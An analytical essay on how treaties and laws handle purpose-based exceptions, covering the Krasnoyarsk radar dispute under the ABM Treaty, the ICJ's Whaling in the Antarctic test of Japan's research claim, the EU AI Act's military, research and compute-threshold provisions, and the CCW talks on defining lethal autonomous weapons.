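| Use of the radar | Where the treaty allowed it |
|---|---|
| Guiding interceptors | At a permitted ABM site or test range |
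| Early warning of missile attack | On the country's edge, facing outward |
| Air defence or air traffic control | Nowhere |
| Tracking objects in space | Anywhere |
| Verifying arms control agreements | Anywhere |

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983 American intelligence found a very large phased-array radar under construction in central Siberia, north of Krasnoyarsk. It was about 740 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. If it was an early-warning radar, it would break both conditions in Article VI(b). When the United States raised the matter that autumn, the Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. If this was true, the radar was lawful whatever its size, location and direction.

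The claim had some basis, because an early-warning radar also detects satellites that pass through its beam. But outsiders could check it against the radar's design, which closely resembled that of eight other Soviet radars that were plainly for early warning. The antenna faces were tilted at an angle suited to objects coming over the horizon. According to Gertz's *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, a secret American report of 1984 found that the radar filled "the last remaining gap" in Soviet warning coverage and could not track space launches. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* (1985), the physicist Michael Lewis used published information to argue that the orientation was ideal for closing that gap and not very useful for following satellites.

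This was an objective test of purpose, and it did not require a visit. Some American officials also suspected that the radar was part of a forbidden nationwide defence. In September 1987 the Soviet government let a group from Congress inspect the site, which helped to test that suspicion. The group found ordinary windows, no protection against nuclear blast and a dependence on outside power. The radar also operated at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of modern radars for guiding interceptors. At such low frequencies, tracking is less precise and nuclear explosions can easily blind the radar. The evidence therefore counted against both the most alarming American theory and the Soviet explanation. It was consistent with an early-warning radar built in the wrong place, probably to save money. Covering the same gap lawfully would have required one or two radars in the far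 north-east, a long way from any major transport route.

Soviet officials conceded in an internal note of December 1986 that the antenna's direction contradicted Article VI(b). In public, the Soviet government accused the United States of violations in turn, over a new phased-array radar it had put into service at Thule in Greenland, outside its national territory, and another it was planning at Fylingdales in England. The charge appears in a set of Soviet talking points, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. The United States said that it was modernising old radars. The Soviet complaint had some merit. The State Department had concluded in its own 1972 analysis that Article VI did not affect existing early-warning radars but prohibited future ones in third countries, and it is debatable whether a new radar of a different type at an old site is an existing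 one.

The Soviet government then tried to change the radar's purpose instead of its location. In 1988 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze offered to make it part of an international space centre. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records his alternative offer to dismantle it if both sides agreed not to withdraw from the treaty for a fixed period, though he thought that would be a pity because the radar was well suited to peaceful joint use. That October the government transferred the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The transfer did not change the direction the antenna faced, and the United States kept insisting on complete demolition. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* complained that the Americans were determined to make the Russians lose face.

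In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month Shevardnadze told parliament that the station was "an open violation of ABM", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He also said that demolishing it would open the way to a treaty on offensive missiles.

The Soviet Union tried to evade the treaty by claiming the exception for space tracking. Without that exception, the radar's size alone would have established a violation. But both countries needed large radars to follow satellites, so the drafters could not leave the exception out. They could have required each side to announce such a radar before building it and to explain why it needed that location and direction. The treaty's measurable rules let others show that the Soviet claim was false, but they did not compel anyone to act. The Standing Consultative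 Commission, where the two sides discussed compliance, had no power to decide a dispute. It took six years, a new Soviet leadership and the prospect of another treaty to get the radar dismantled. The radar never operated, and Lewis had counted it as a success that the treaty exposed such a breach long before it mattered militarily.

A decade later, Russia accused the United States of violating the treaty with a radar at Vardø, Norway, near the Russian border. The United States and Norway said that the radar only tracked space debris. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says US Radar Violates ABM Treaty* quotes a Russian general who was confident that its main purpose was missile defence. The radar was a steerable dish, not a phased array, so the limit in Statement F did not apply and the dispute was only about the radar's purpose.

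### "Other physical principles"

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) studied lasers and particle beams, some of them for use in orbit, and Article V seemed to forbid developing or testing any ABM weapon in space. On 6 October 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted such development and testing for systems based on "new physical concepts". His statement caused a furor inside and outside the administration, according to Harbour in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*.

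McFarlane's claim depended on Agreed Statement D. It says that if ABM systems "based on other physical principles" are "created in the future", with components that can replace interceptors, launchers or radars, then specific limits on them "would be subject to discussion" and agreement by amendment. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, built what became known as the broad interpretation on it:

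1. Article II lists three components, so "ABM systems" means systems made of those components.
2. Article V bans space-based "ABM systems", so it does not cover a laser in orbit.
3. Only Statement D deals with new technologies. It requires the parties to agree before anyone deploys them, but it assumes that someone may first "create" them, which includes development and testing.

Sofaer's best argument was that if Article II already covered future systems, Article III already banned their deployment and Statement D was redundant. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a statement of the broad case, also cites Article V(2), which bans launchers that reload rapidly but doesn't mention lasers that can fire continuously, as a sign that the drafters were thinking only of missiles. The negotiating history gave Sofaer some support too. According to an undated State Department paper, the United States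 had tried and failed to ban all substitute devices, and Statement D "was a compromise to fill this hole".

Supporters of the older, narrow interpretation answered that Article II defines a system by its function, and that the word "currently" shows the three components are examples from 1972. They also pointed to the opening of Statement D, which gives its aim as ensuring compliance with the deployment limits in Article III. Those limits concern fixed sites on land, where the treaty allows testing, so a party could lawfully "create" a ground-based laser but would have to negotiate before deploying it. On this reading, "created" has a clear meaning and Article V still applies to space. Statement D also calls the future devices "ABM systems", the same term used in Article V.

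The redundancy argument is weaker than it looks. The negotiators settled Statement D before they finished Article III. Statement D also supplies a test that the treaty lacks, since it covers only devices that could substitute for a listed component, not those that merely assist one. Article V(2) proves little, because a rule about reloading launchers need not mention weapons that have no launchers.

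The evidence for the narrow reading is stronger outside the text. In September 1971 the American negotiator Sidney Graybeal asked his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, whether the draft of Article V covered "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed that it did. That December another American proposed the word "currently" specifically to include future systems. The Soviets mainly resisted a ban on deploying new technologies at fixed sites. In 1972 the defense secretary told the Senate that the ban on space-based systems applied to lasers, and Senator James Buckley voted against the treaty for that reason. Both governments then followed the narrow reading for thirteen years. Under the Vienna Convention's rules, such practice carries more weight than the drafting record on which Sofaer mostly relied.

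Eight of the American negotiators, led by Gerard Smith, rejected the broad reading in a public letter in March 1987. The exception was Paul Nitze, by then a senior adviser to Reagan, who had changed his mind in 1985 and supported it. In speeches that month, Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, denied that the text was ambiguous, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reports. He also found that the other evidence favoured the narrow reading. Sofaer had by then withdrawn his claim that the Senate's record supported him, blaming "young lawyers" on his staff. Others still defended the broad reading, including Holmes and Weinrod (1987) in *Weighing the Evidence*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation.

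The administration never acted on the broad reading. Within days of McFarlane's statement, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the broad reading was fully justified but that SDI tests would keep to the narrow one. Late in 1987 Congress barred spending on tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to it.

Sofaer's argument would have turned a definition by function into a list of 1972 technology, giving the treaty the same weakness as the word "projectiles" in 1899. The narrow reading left a practical problem, because it was unclear whether a small laser experiment in orbit was a "component". According to another State Department memorandum, Nitze and the delegation's former legal adviser, John Rhinelander, agreed in a 1987 conversation that this was the central issue, not the choice between the broad and narrow readings. Nitze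 had discussed a solution with the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, which was to list the new technologies and set a capability threshold for each, much as Statement F did for radars. The two governments never adopted such a list.

### Speed limits for theatre defences

The two sides did try using numbers to set a different boundary, the one between strategic and theatre defences. Theatre defences protect troops or a region against shorter-range missiles, and the treaty did not restrict them. But Article VI(a) forbade giving them "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and the treaty did not define "strategic". In 1972 the two sides had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. By the 1990s China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres, so a defence against it might count as an ABM system.

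The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) describes the negotiations that began in 1993 over which systems counted as ABM systems. The United States proposed that an interceptor should count as an ABM weapon only if tests had shown that it could destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres per second. Strategic missiles reach at least 7 kilometres per second. Russia wanted to limit the speed of the interceptors as well, because it thought that a system might be able to stop Russian missiles even if nobody had tested it against one.

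The agreements of September 1997 divided theatre systems into two groups by interceptor speed. An interceptor that had never exceeded 3 kilometres per second was lawful, whatever its purpose, as long as its test targets stayed within 5 kilometres per second and a range of 3,500 kilometres. The same target limits applied to faster interceptors, and the parties could not base interceptors in space. But meeting these conditions did not make a faster system lawful, and each country still had to decide for itself whether its system complied with the treaty. Some Russian observers believed that both sides had to agree before deployment, but the Clinton administration denied this.

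The American army's new interceptor, at about 2.8 kilometres per second, was just slow enough to be permitted automatically. The navy's planned designs, at 4 to 4.8 kilometres per second, were too fast, and the United States cleared that programme through its own review. The other side could hope to check the target limits by observing a test and taking measurements. As Russia had pointed out, however, those limits restricted what a country tested, not what its interceptors could do. In November 2020 a later and larger interceptor from the navy's programme destroyed a target that imitated an intercontinental missile.

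President Clinton never sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate, so they did not come into force. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty under Article XV, a self-judging clause like the one in the 1963 test ban treaty. He cited the danger of attack by terrorists and hostile states, not a Russian violation. The treaty ended six months later, in June 2002.

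## The Whaling case: how a court tested a stated purpose

No court ever ruled on the Soviet claim about the purpose of the radar near Krasnoyarsk. The most detailed ruling on a claim of that kind is the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The judges had to decide whether Japan was killing whales "for purposes of scientific research", which the whaling convention permits. They ruled against Japan without deciding what its officials really wanted. States that keep dangerous germs or nerve agents rely on similar exceptions for research and protection, so the court's method could also apply to weapons.

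### The moratorium and the research exception

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling has its detailed rules in a Schedule. The International Whaling Commission, which has one member from each party, can amend the Schedule by a three-quarters majority, but an amendment does not bind a state that objects in time. In 1982 the Commission set the catch limits for killing whales "for commercial purposes" at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. Japan objected but withdrew its objection in 1986 under American pressure, so this moratorium bound it after the 1986–87 season.

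Article VIII lets any government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and set the limits on number and other conditions it "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention, including the moratorium. The article also requires the permit holder to process the carcasses as far as practicable, so selling the meat is lawful.

In its first season under the moratorium, Japan began a research programme called JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, began in November 2005, roughly doubled the annual target for minke whales, and added fin and humpback whales. Australia took Japan to court in May 2010, arguing that the research was a cover for commercial whaling, and New Zealand intervened with similar arguments.

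Both the moratorium and the exception depend on purpose, so whaling that was neither commercial nor scientific might have fallen under neither. The court held that the moratorium covers all whaling outside Article VIII, except subsistence hunting by aboriginal peoples. The moratorium therefore applied if Japan's claim to the exception failed, and Australia did not have to prove that Japan was whaling for profit.

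### Who decides what is research

Japan argued that the state issuing the permit decides whether the whaling is for scientific research. Only the whalers' own government can issue a permit, and Japan said this government is best placed to evaluate the research and has a "margin of appreciation" in doing so. It pointed to the words "thinks fit" in the treaty. In Japan's view, a court could step in only if the decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith.

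Australia replied that the power to issue a permit does not include the power to decide whether the permit meets the article's conditions. If it did, any party could exempt itself from rules the Commission had made for a shared resource.

The court agreed with Australia on this point. A government may refuse a permit or set its conditions, but whether the killing is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". This fits the grammar of Article VIII, where "thinks fit" refers to the limits and conditions, not to the purpose. The court had treated claims of self-defence in much the same way. It looked most closely at the number of whales, which the article expressly leaves to the government. This is Japan's best answer, but a government has that choice only if the permit is for research, and a catch much larger than the research could use is evidence that it is not.

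By the end of the hearings, the two sides had moved closer together, and Japan accepted that its decision had to be "objectively reasonable", supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence. Owada (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada*, traced this wording to a World Trade Organization ruling on hormones in beef. In that case the judges could ask whether a government's risk assessment had respectable scientific support, but not whether it was correct.

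### The two-step test

The court first asked whether the programme involved scientific research. Australia proposed four criteria: clear and achievable aims, lethal methods only where nothing else would work, peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The judges thought these criteria described good research but did not define research itself. They offered no alternative definition, and found that JARPA II, which had stated questions and collected data systematically, could "broadly be characterized as 'scientific research'".

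That was not enough for Japan to win, because the killing also had to be "for purposes of" the research. In the second step, the court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. It did not judge whether the aims were worthwhile or the design the best available. It considered seven things:

- the decision to use lethal methods
- the scale of the killing
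- how the researchers chose their sample sizes
- how the targets compared with the actual catch
- the programme's time frame
- its scientific output
- its cooperation with related research

Under this test, an official's private motives cannot help or harm the state's case. The judges accepted that governments often have several goals, so a wish to keep whalers employed would not disqualify a genuine study. But that wish could not justify killing any extra whales, because "the research objectives alone must be sufficient to justify the programme". Similarly, Japan could sell the meat to pay for research, but could not raise money by killing more whales than the research reasonably needed.

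### The evidence on JARPA II

| Species | Annual target | Actual catch | Period used to set the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10 per cent | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 | 6 years |
| Fin | 50, after two trial years at 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons | 12 years |
| Humpback | 50, after two trial years at zero | None | 12 years |

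In JARPA's later years, its target for minke whales was 400, plus or minus 10 per cent. Japan said it needed to take more whales under JARPA II because the new programme was more ambitious and would monitor the Antarctic ecosystem and model how whale species compete for food. The court found that the two programmes overlapped considerably, and Japan had described their research items and methods as "basically the same". Japan had also launched JARPA II a year before the Commission's Scientific Committee held its final review of JARPA. Japan said that waiting would have interrupted data collection, but that explanation made the two programmes look even more alike.

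The parties agreed on the statistics behind the *sample sizes*, the number of whales to kill each year. The number depends on how small a change the researchers want to detect, how certain they want to be and how long they are willing to wait. For a steady trend, the relationship is roughly:

whales needed per year ≈ constant ÷ (yearly change² × number of years³)

One of Japan's examples was the proportion of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. By Japan's own calculations, if the proportion started at 90 per cent, researchers would need 663 whales a year to detect a fall of 1.5 per cent a year in six years, but only 87 a year to detect it in twelve. The twelve-year study would kill about a quarter as many whales in total. If researchers only needed to detect a fall of 2 per cent a year, the six-year study would need 348 whales a year.

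Choices like these largely determined the size of the hunt, and the research plan explained few of them. Australia said that Japan had started with a figure of about 850 and worked backwards. The court did not fully adopt this claim, but noted that the unexplained choices "consistently lead to a sample size of approximately 850". Japan gave different reasons at different times for using a six-year period for minke whales, and its own expert, the Norwegian scientist Lars Walløe, called the period arbitrary. For the other two species, Japan had calculated that it would need at least 131 whales a year to detect a change in the age of maturity, then set the target at 50.

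Those small targets weakened the case for the large one. Japan had justified its target of 850 minke whales by the need to study competition among three species, but the planned samples of the other two were too small to be useful. Japan kept the same aims and targets even though it took no humpbacks, at the request of the Commission's chair, and very few fin whales, partly because its main ship could not haul large ones aboard.

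Japan blamed the shortfall in minke whales on a fire aboard the ship and on sabotage by the campaign group Sea Shepherd. The court accepted that sabotage might have contributed, but pointed to catches of 505 and 551 in two seasons before the incidents Japan described. Japan also argued that smaller catches could still give useful results if the study ran longer or accepted less precision. That argument probably hurt its case more than the shortfall did, since it suggested that the target of 850 had never been necessary.

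On *non-lethal methods*, the judges accepted that researchers cannot examine a whale's stomach contents or internal organs without killing it, so they did not find lethal sampling unreasonable in itself. But they found no evidence that Japan had studied whether skin samples, satellite tags or sighting surveys could replace some of the killing. When a judge asked for such a study, Japan cited a one-page summary of a 1997 debate and an unpublished 2007 paper, both about JARPA. The 2007 paper called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of the research.

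By the time of the judgment, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's aims. The court acknowledged that the main results were not due until the six-year and twelve-year periods had ended, so the small number of papers is weaker evidence than it looks.

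Motive still played some part in the judgment. The court quoted the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency, who told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that the programme was needed for "a stable supply of minke whale meat". It used the remark to answer Japan's claim that research whaling, unlike commercial whaling, also takes species of little value. The evidence on scale could have supported the result without this remark.

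### The vote and the dissents

The court held, by twelve votes to four, that the JARPA II permits were not for purposes of scientific research. Japan had therefore broken the moratorium in every year since 2005 that it issued them. The court ordered Japan to revoke the existing permits and issue no more for that programme.

The French judge Ronny Abraham criticised the test most directly. In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham* (2014), he agreed that the permitting state's own view is not decisive. But he argued that "for purposes of" ordinarily refers to someone's real aims, and that a mismatch between aims and methods shows only that the research is poor, not that it isn't research. Because Australia was in effect accusing Japan of bad faith, he would have presumed good faith and required strong evidence against it. Writing that "doubts are not proof", he objected that the majority had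 instead made Japan prove its case and then added up its own doubts.

Abraham is right that the majority's test can condemn an honest but badly documented programme. The court conceded that a lack of transparency did not necessarily mean Japan's choices lacked scientific justification. But Abraham's alternative is also objective. He would have ruled against Japan if its methods were manifestly unsuited to its aims, or if the sample was manifestly excessive. He and the majority differed over how large the mismatch had to be and who had to prove it. The majority has the better argument on the burden of proof, because Japan was claiming an exception and only Japan knew how it had arrived at a sample size of 850. But the majority could have defended this rule more fully, and a commentary on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, criticised it for explaining the shift in the burden poorly.

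Owada objected that judges are not qualified to assess the design of research, and thought the convention left that task to the Scientific Committee. Yusuf (2014), in *Whaling in the Antarctic (diss. op. Yusuf)*, also assigned it to the Committee, and called the majority's standard "extraneous and undefined". The Committee knows more about whales than the judges do, but it cannot make binding decisions. In 2005, 63 of its participants refused to take part in the review of JARPA II because the review of JARPA was unfinished, but Japan went ahead with JARPA II anyway.

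### What Japan did next

Japan cancelled its lethal Antarctic research for the 2014–15 season. The judgment did not forbid a new programme, though the court said it expected Japan to take account of its reasoning. In November 2014 Japan published a new plan, NEWREP-A, in which it dropped fin and humpback whales and proposed killing 333 minke whales a year for twelve years. That was about 60 per cent below the old target, but more than three times the catch of 2012–13. An expert panel convened by the Commission found that the plan did not demonstrate a need for lethal sampling.

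On 6 October 2015 Japan amended its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about research on, or the conservation, management or exploitation of, "living resources of the sea". Its whaling fleet sailed for the Antarctic less than two months later and took 333 minke whales in each of the next four seasons. The new programme may have been reasonable by the court's standard, since Japan had corrected some of the faults in the old one, but Australia could no longer challenge it in the court under that declaration.

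In September 2018 the Commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. That December Japan, one of the convention's main whaling states, announced that it would leave. The convention requires a departing state to give notice but not reasons, and the withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day and stopped hunting whales in the Antarctic, as Australia had wanted.

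### Using the test on weapons

A weapons treaty could use the same questions. A government that says it keeps anthrax for vaccine research could have to explain why it needs the amount it holds, whether a harmless substitute would do, and what the work has produced. Inspectors already ask some of these questions under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The whaling judgment adds a way to examine how a government chose its quantities, and a rule that a second motive cannot justify any part of those quantities.

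The test is best at detecting programmes that are larger than their stated purpose requires, and JARPA II was vulnerable because it was large. The test would be much less useful in the dispute over defensive research on biological weapons, where a genuine study may need only one model bomblet or a few grams of an altered germ, and a state may still learn from it how to build a weapon. The test is also slow. Japan hunted under JARPA II for nine seasons before the court ruled, and a state could complete a weapons programme in that time.

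The case also depended on two conditions that weapons treaties rarely meet, the first of which was that the court had jurisdiction. Both states had accepted the court's authority in advance, and the judges unanimously rejected Japan's objection that an Australian reservation about maritime boundaries excluded the case. Neither the biological nor the chemical weapons convention lets one party take another to the court without that party's consent.

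The second was access to facts. The whaling rules required Japan to submit its aims and planned catch to the Scientific Committee before it issued permits. The court held, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met this duty, and the research plan Japan submitted became the main evidence against it. Scientists for both sides also answered questions in open court. A defence ministry would resist disclosing so much about work on pathogens, and a state that expects its plan to be used against it may write a vaguer one. A weapons treaty could reduce that problem by requiring each state to justify its quantities before work starts, and by counting a missing explanation against the state.

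The treaty itself could also give the court jurisdiction. Japan avoided further review by amending its voluntary declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction. If the whaling convention had contained a jurisdiction clause, Japan would have had to leave the convention to avoid review, which it was willing to do a few years later.

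## Rules on AI now in force or agreed: what is exempt and why

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, builds in the outside review and access to documents that made the whaling judgment possible. As a regulation, it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state, and regulators and courts can demand documents and punish breaches. But it exempts large areas of activity because of their purpose.

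### Manipulation by "objective" or "effect"

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain AI practices since February 2025, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One ban covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. It applies only if the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

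The ban's phrase "the objective, or the effect" combines purpose-based and outcome-based wording, and either is enough. Suppose a lender tunes a sales chatbot to close more deals, and the chatbot starts frightening customers into ruinous loans. The effect counts even if the lender never wanted it, and the Act's preamble confirms that the harm need not be intended. The lender could still argue that it did not use a manipulative technique "purposefully", since no employee chose one. A neighbouring ban, on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, uses the same phrase but omits "purposefully", so that argument would not help if the customers were targeted because they were poor.

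Other parts of Article 5 describe an activity. Nobody may use AI to build a face recognition database by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, whatever the purpose. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The police may not use live face recognition in public places unless they strictly need it for one of a few listed objectives, such as finding a kidnap victim or preventing a terrorist attack. This exception depends on purpose, but the police don't have the final say on whether a use qualifies, because a court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

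### Military, security and research purposes

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. According to the preamble, this is because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states and because public international law is the better framework for AI used with lethal force. The second reason explains only part of the exclusion, which would also cover an army's software for deciding promotions if it served only military purposes.

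"Exclusively" narrows the exception, so a supplier who adds a civilian purpose to a product brings it under the law. "Sole" had the opposite effect in the gas declaration of 1899, because it narrowed the ban.

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model and sells products based on it to banks, a police force and an army in the EU. An AI *model* is the trained component, and an AI *system* is the product built around it. The answers below follow Article 2 and the preamble.

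| What happens | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A bank uses the product to assess loan applicants | Yes |
| The police use it to analyse evidence | Yes, because law enforcement is not an excluded purpose |
| The army uses the same product to choose targets | Not to the army's use, but the company must still comply because it also sells the product to civilians |
| The army lends its system to a civilian flood-relief agency | Yes, and the agency must make sure the system complies |
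| The company builds a separate product for the army alone | Not to that product, but the model remains covered because civilians can also buy it |
| The company trains a new model for the army alone | Unclear, because the exclusion mentions AI systems and not models |

The exclusion therefore depends on how a product is used as well as on the product itself. A civilian product is still covered by the law after an army buys it, but the law doesn't restrict the army's use of its copy just because civilians use the product too. The army benefits somewhat from the company's civilian duties, because the company has had to test and document the model. A company that wants to avoid those duties has a reason to build a separate military version.

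In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The case concerned a French rule that made telephone and internet companies keep their customers' data. The Act's wording differs from the law in that case, so the ruling may not fully apply, but a police force that relabelled ordinary crime work as national security would probably have to justify the label.

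Two exclusions cover research. The first applies to systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The second applies to research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, but not to tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore study a manipulative chatbot in its laboratory, but a company can't keep selling one by describing its customers' use as research.

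It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that its developer never sells. The preamble treats a company's own model as on the market if the company builds it into a product, but exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used a very capable model only to help its staff design the next one could claim that exception. The Act would then cover the work only once it led to a product, which may be late if the danger comes from the model itself.

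### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model has *systemic risk* if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so a model is presumed to have these capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

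A developer can estimate the total before training starts. For most language models it is roughly:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the model. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the presumption applies.

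This is a presumption clause that the provider can rebut, under Article 52:

1. The provider tells the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. With that notice it may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It has to substantiate the argument.
3. If the Commission is not persuaded, it rejects the argument and the model keeps its classification.

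A provider might rebut the presumption by showing that a huge training run had failed and left its model well behind the leaders. Promising to use a capable model only for good purposes would not help, because the presumption concerns what the model can do. Greenberg's proposed presumption for the Non-Proliferation Treaty concerned purpose instead. The ABM Treaty's limit on radar potential is a closer parallel, but it exempted certain uses, whereas a provider that exceeds the FLOP threshold has to argue about the model's capabilities.

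The threshold will become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold or designate a model below it whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. To judge equivalence, the Commission looks at evidence such as test results and the number of users. The threshold gives the Commission and providers a clear starting point, but staying just under it doesn't guarantee an exemption. Some draft treaties against superintelligence also use training operations as a limit.

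### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to come into force. Governments that ratify it agree to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever AI could interfere with them, but it does not ban particular products.

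Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention. A state is "not required" to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

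"Relating to" is much looser than the EU's "exclusively". If a government bought one system to watch its border for both enemy troops and migrants, the EU exclusion would not cover the migration work. Under the convention, the government could try to describe the whole project as defence. The security clause doesn't say that the state decides what its interests require, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice treated a similar omission as leaving that question open to review. But the convention gives no court the power to hear such a dispute, which the parties are supposed to settle by negotiation or other peaceful means.

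### Defining an autonomous weapon

Both European instruments leave out military AI, so the main talks on weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols already restrict incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

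A late draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon can still meet this definition if an operator sets the parameters of the target. An earlier definition, quoted by Sari (2026), has only "select and engage". Adding "identify" might seem to help a state that keeps a person involved in identifying targets, because the weapon must be able to do all three things. Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that delegates were still discussing new wording from the ICRC on these functions in September 2025.

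The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, closed most of that gap before the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In a transcript published by the United Nations, he said for the record that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of". The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on design purpose or primary function. A weapon that can do all three tasks alone is therefore covered even if its owner normally has a person do one of them, and its maker can't avoid the definition by calling the autonomous mode a secondary feature. Ireland had opposed wording about design for that reason, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

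In the same debate, delegates still saw a loophole in the sentence that excludes weapons sent against a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", since a "specific group" might mean every tank in a district, with the weapon choosing among them. Ireland worried that an operator's original judgement about the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon flies, and backed a Brazilian proposal to address this. The chair answered Bangladesh by recording that the people planning the attack must have picked out the group themselves, for example a particular formation. If they name only a category and leave the weapon to find its members, the definition covers the weapon. That reading is sensible, but it rests on a chair's statement, much as self-defence under the Kellogg–Briand Pact rested on diplomatic notes.

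The draft also compromises on the word "lethal". SIPRI reports that most states wanted to delete it, while China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it. The draft keeps the word but adds that a weapon remains covered when a particular use only injures people or damages objects. Without that addition, a state could have argued that an autonomous weapon for destroying radars was not lethal.

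### What the experts' text would forbid

The December 2025 draft prohibits using autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or are "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of war). It also prohibits using them if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires. The draft makes no exception for self-defence, because the law of war binds attackers and defenders alike.

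These bans add less than they seem to, because a weapon that can't be used lawfully was already unlawful to use. The measures on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" are more practical. Under them, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own, and should be able to deactivate the weapon in time. Others can check some of these measures against a weapon's design and orders, but the draft uses "should" and sets no numerical limits.

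The draft would let states keep, acquire or transfer unlawful autonomous weapons solely for training and developing countermeasures, in the minimum quantity necessary. It does not list manufacture among the permitted acts, so a state could apparently study a captured drone but not build a copy. The draft is clearer on this point than the Biological Weapons Convention was on the American model bomblet. The draft would also favour states that can capture or buy a rival's weapon.

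The final report was weaker. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among those that insisted on changes. The group removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability and reliability, and narrowed the scope from international law in general to the law of war. Removing the references to design and development matters because the features that make a weapon controllable are largely settled before it reaches a battlefield. The report still says that complying with the law requires human control and judgement.

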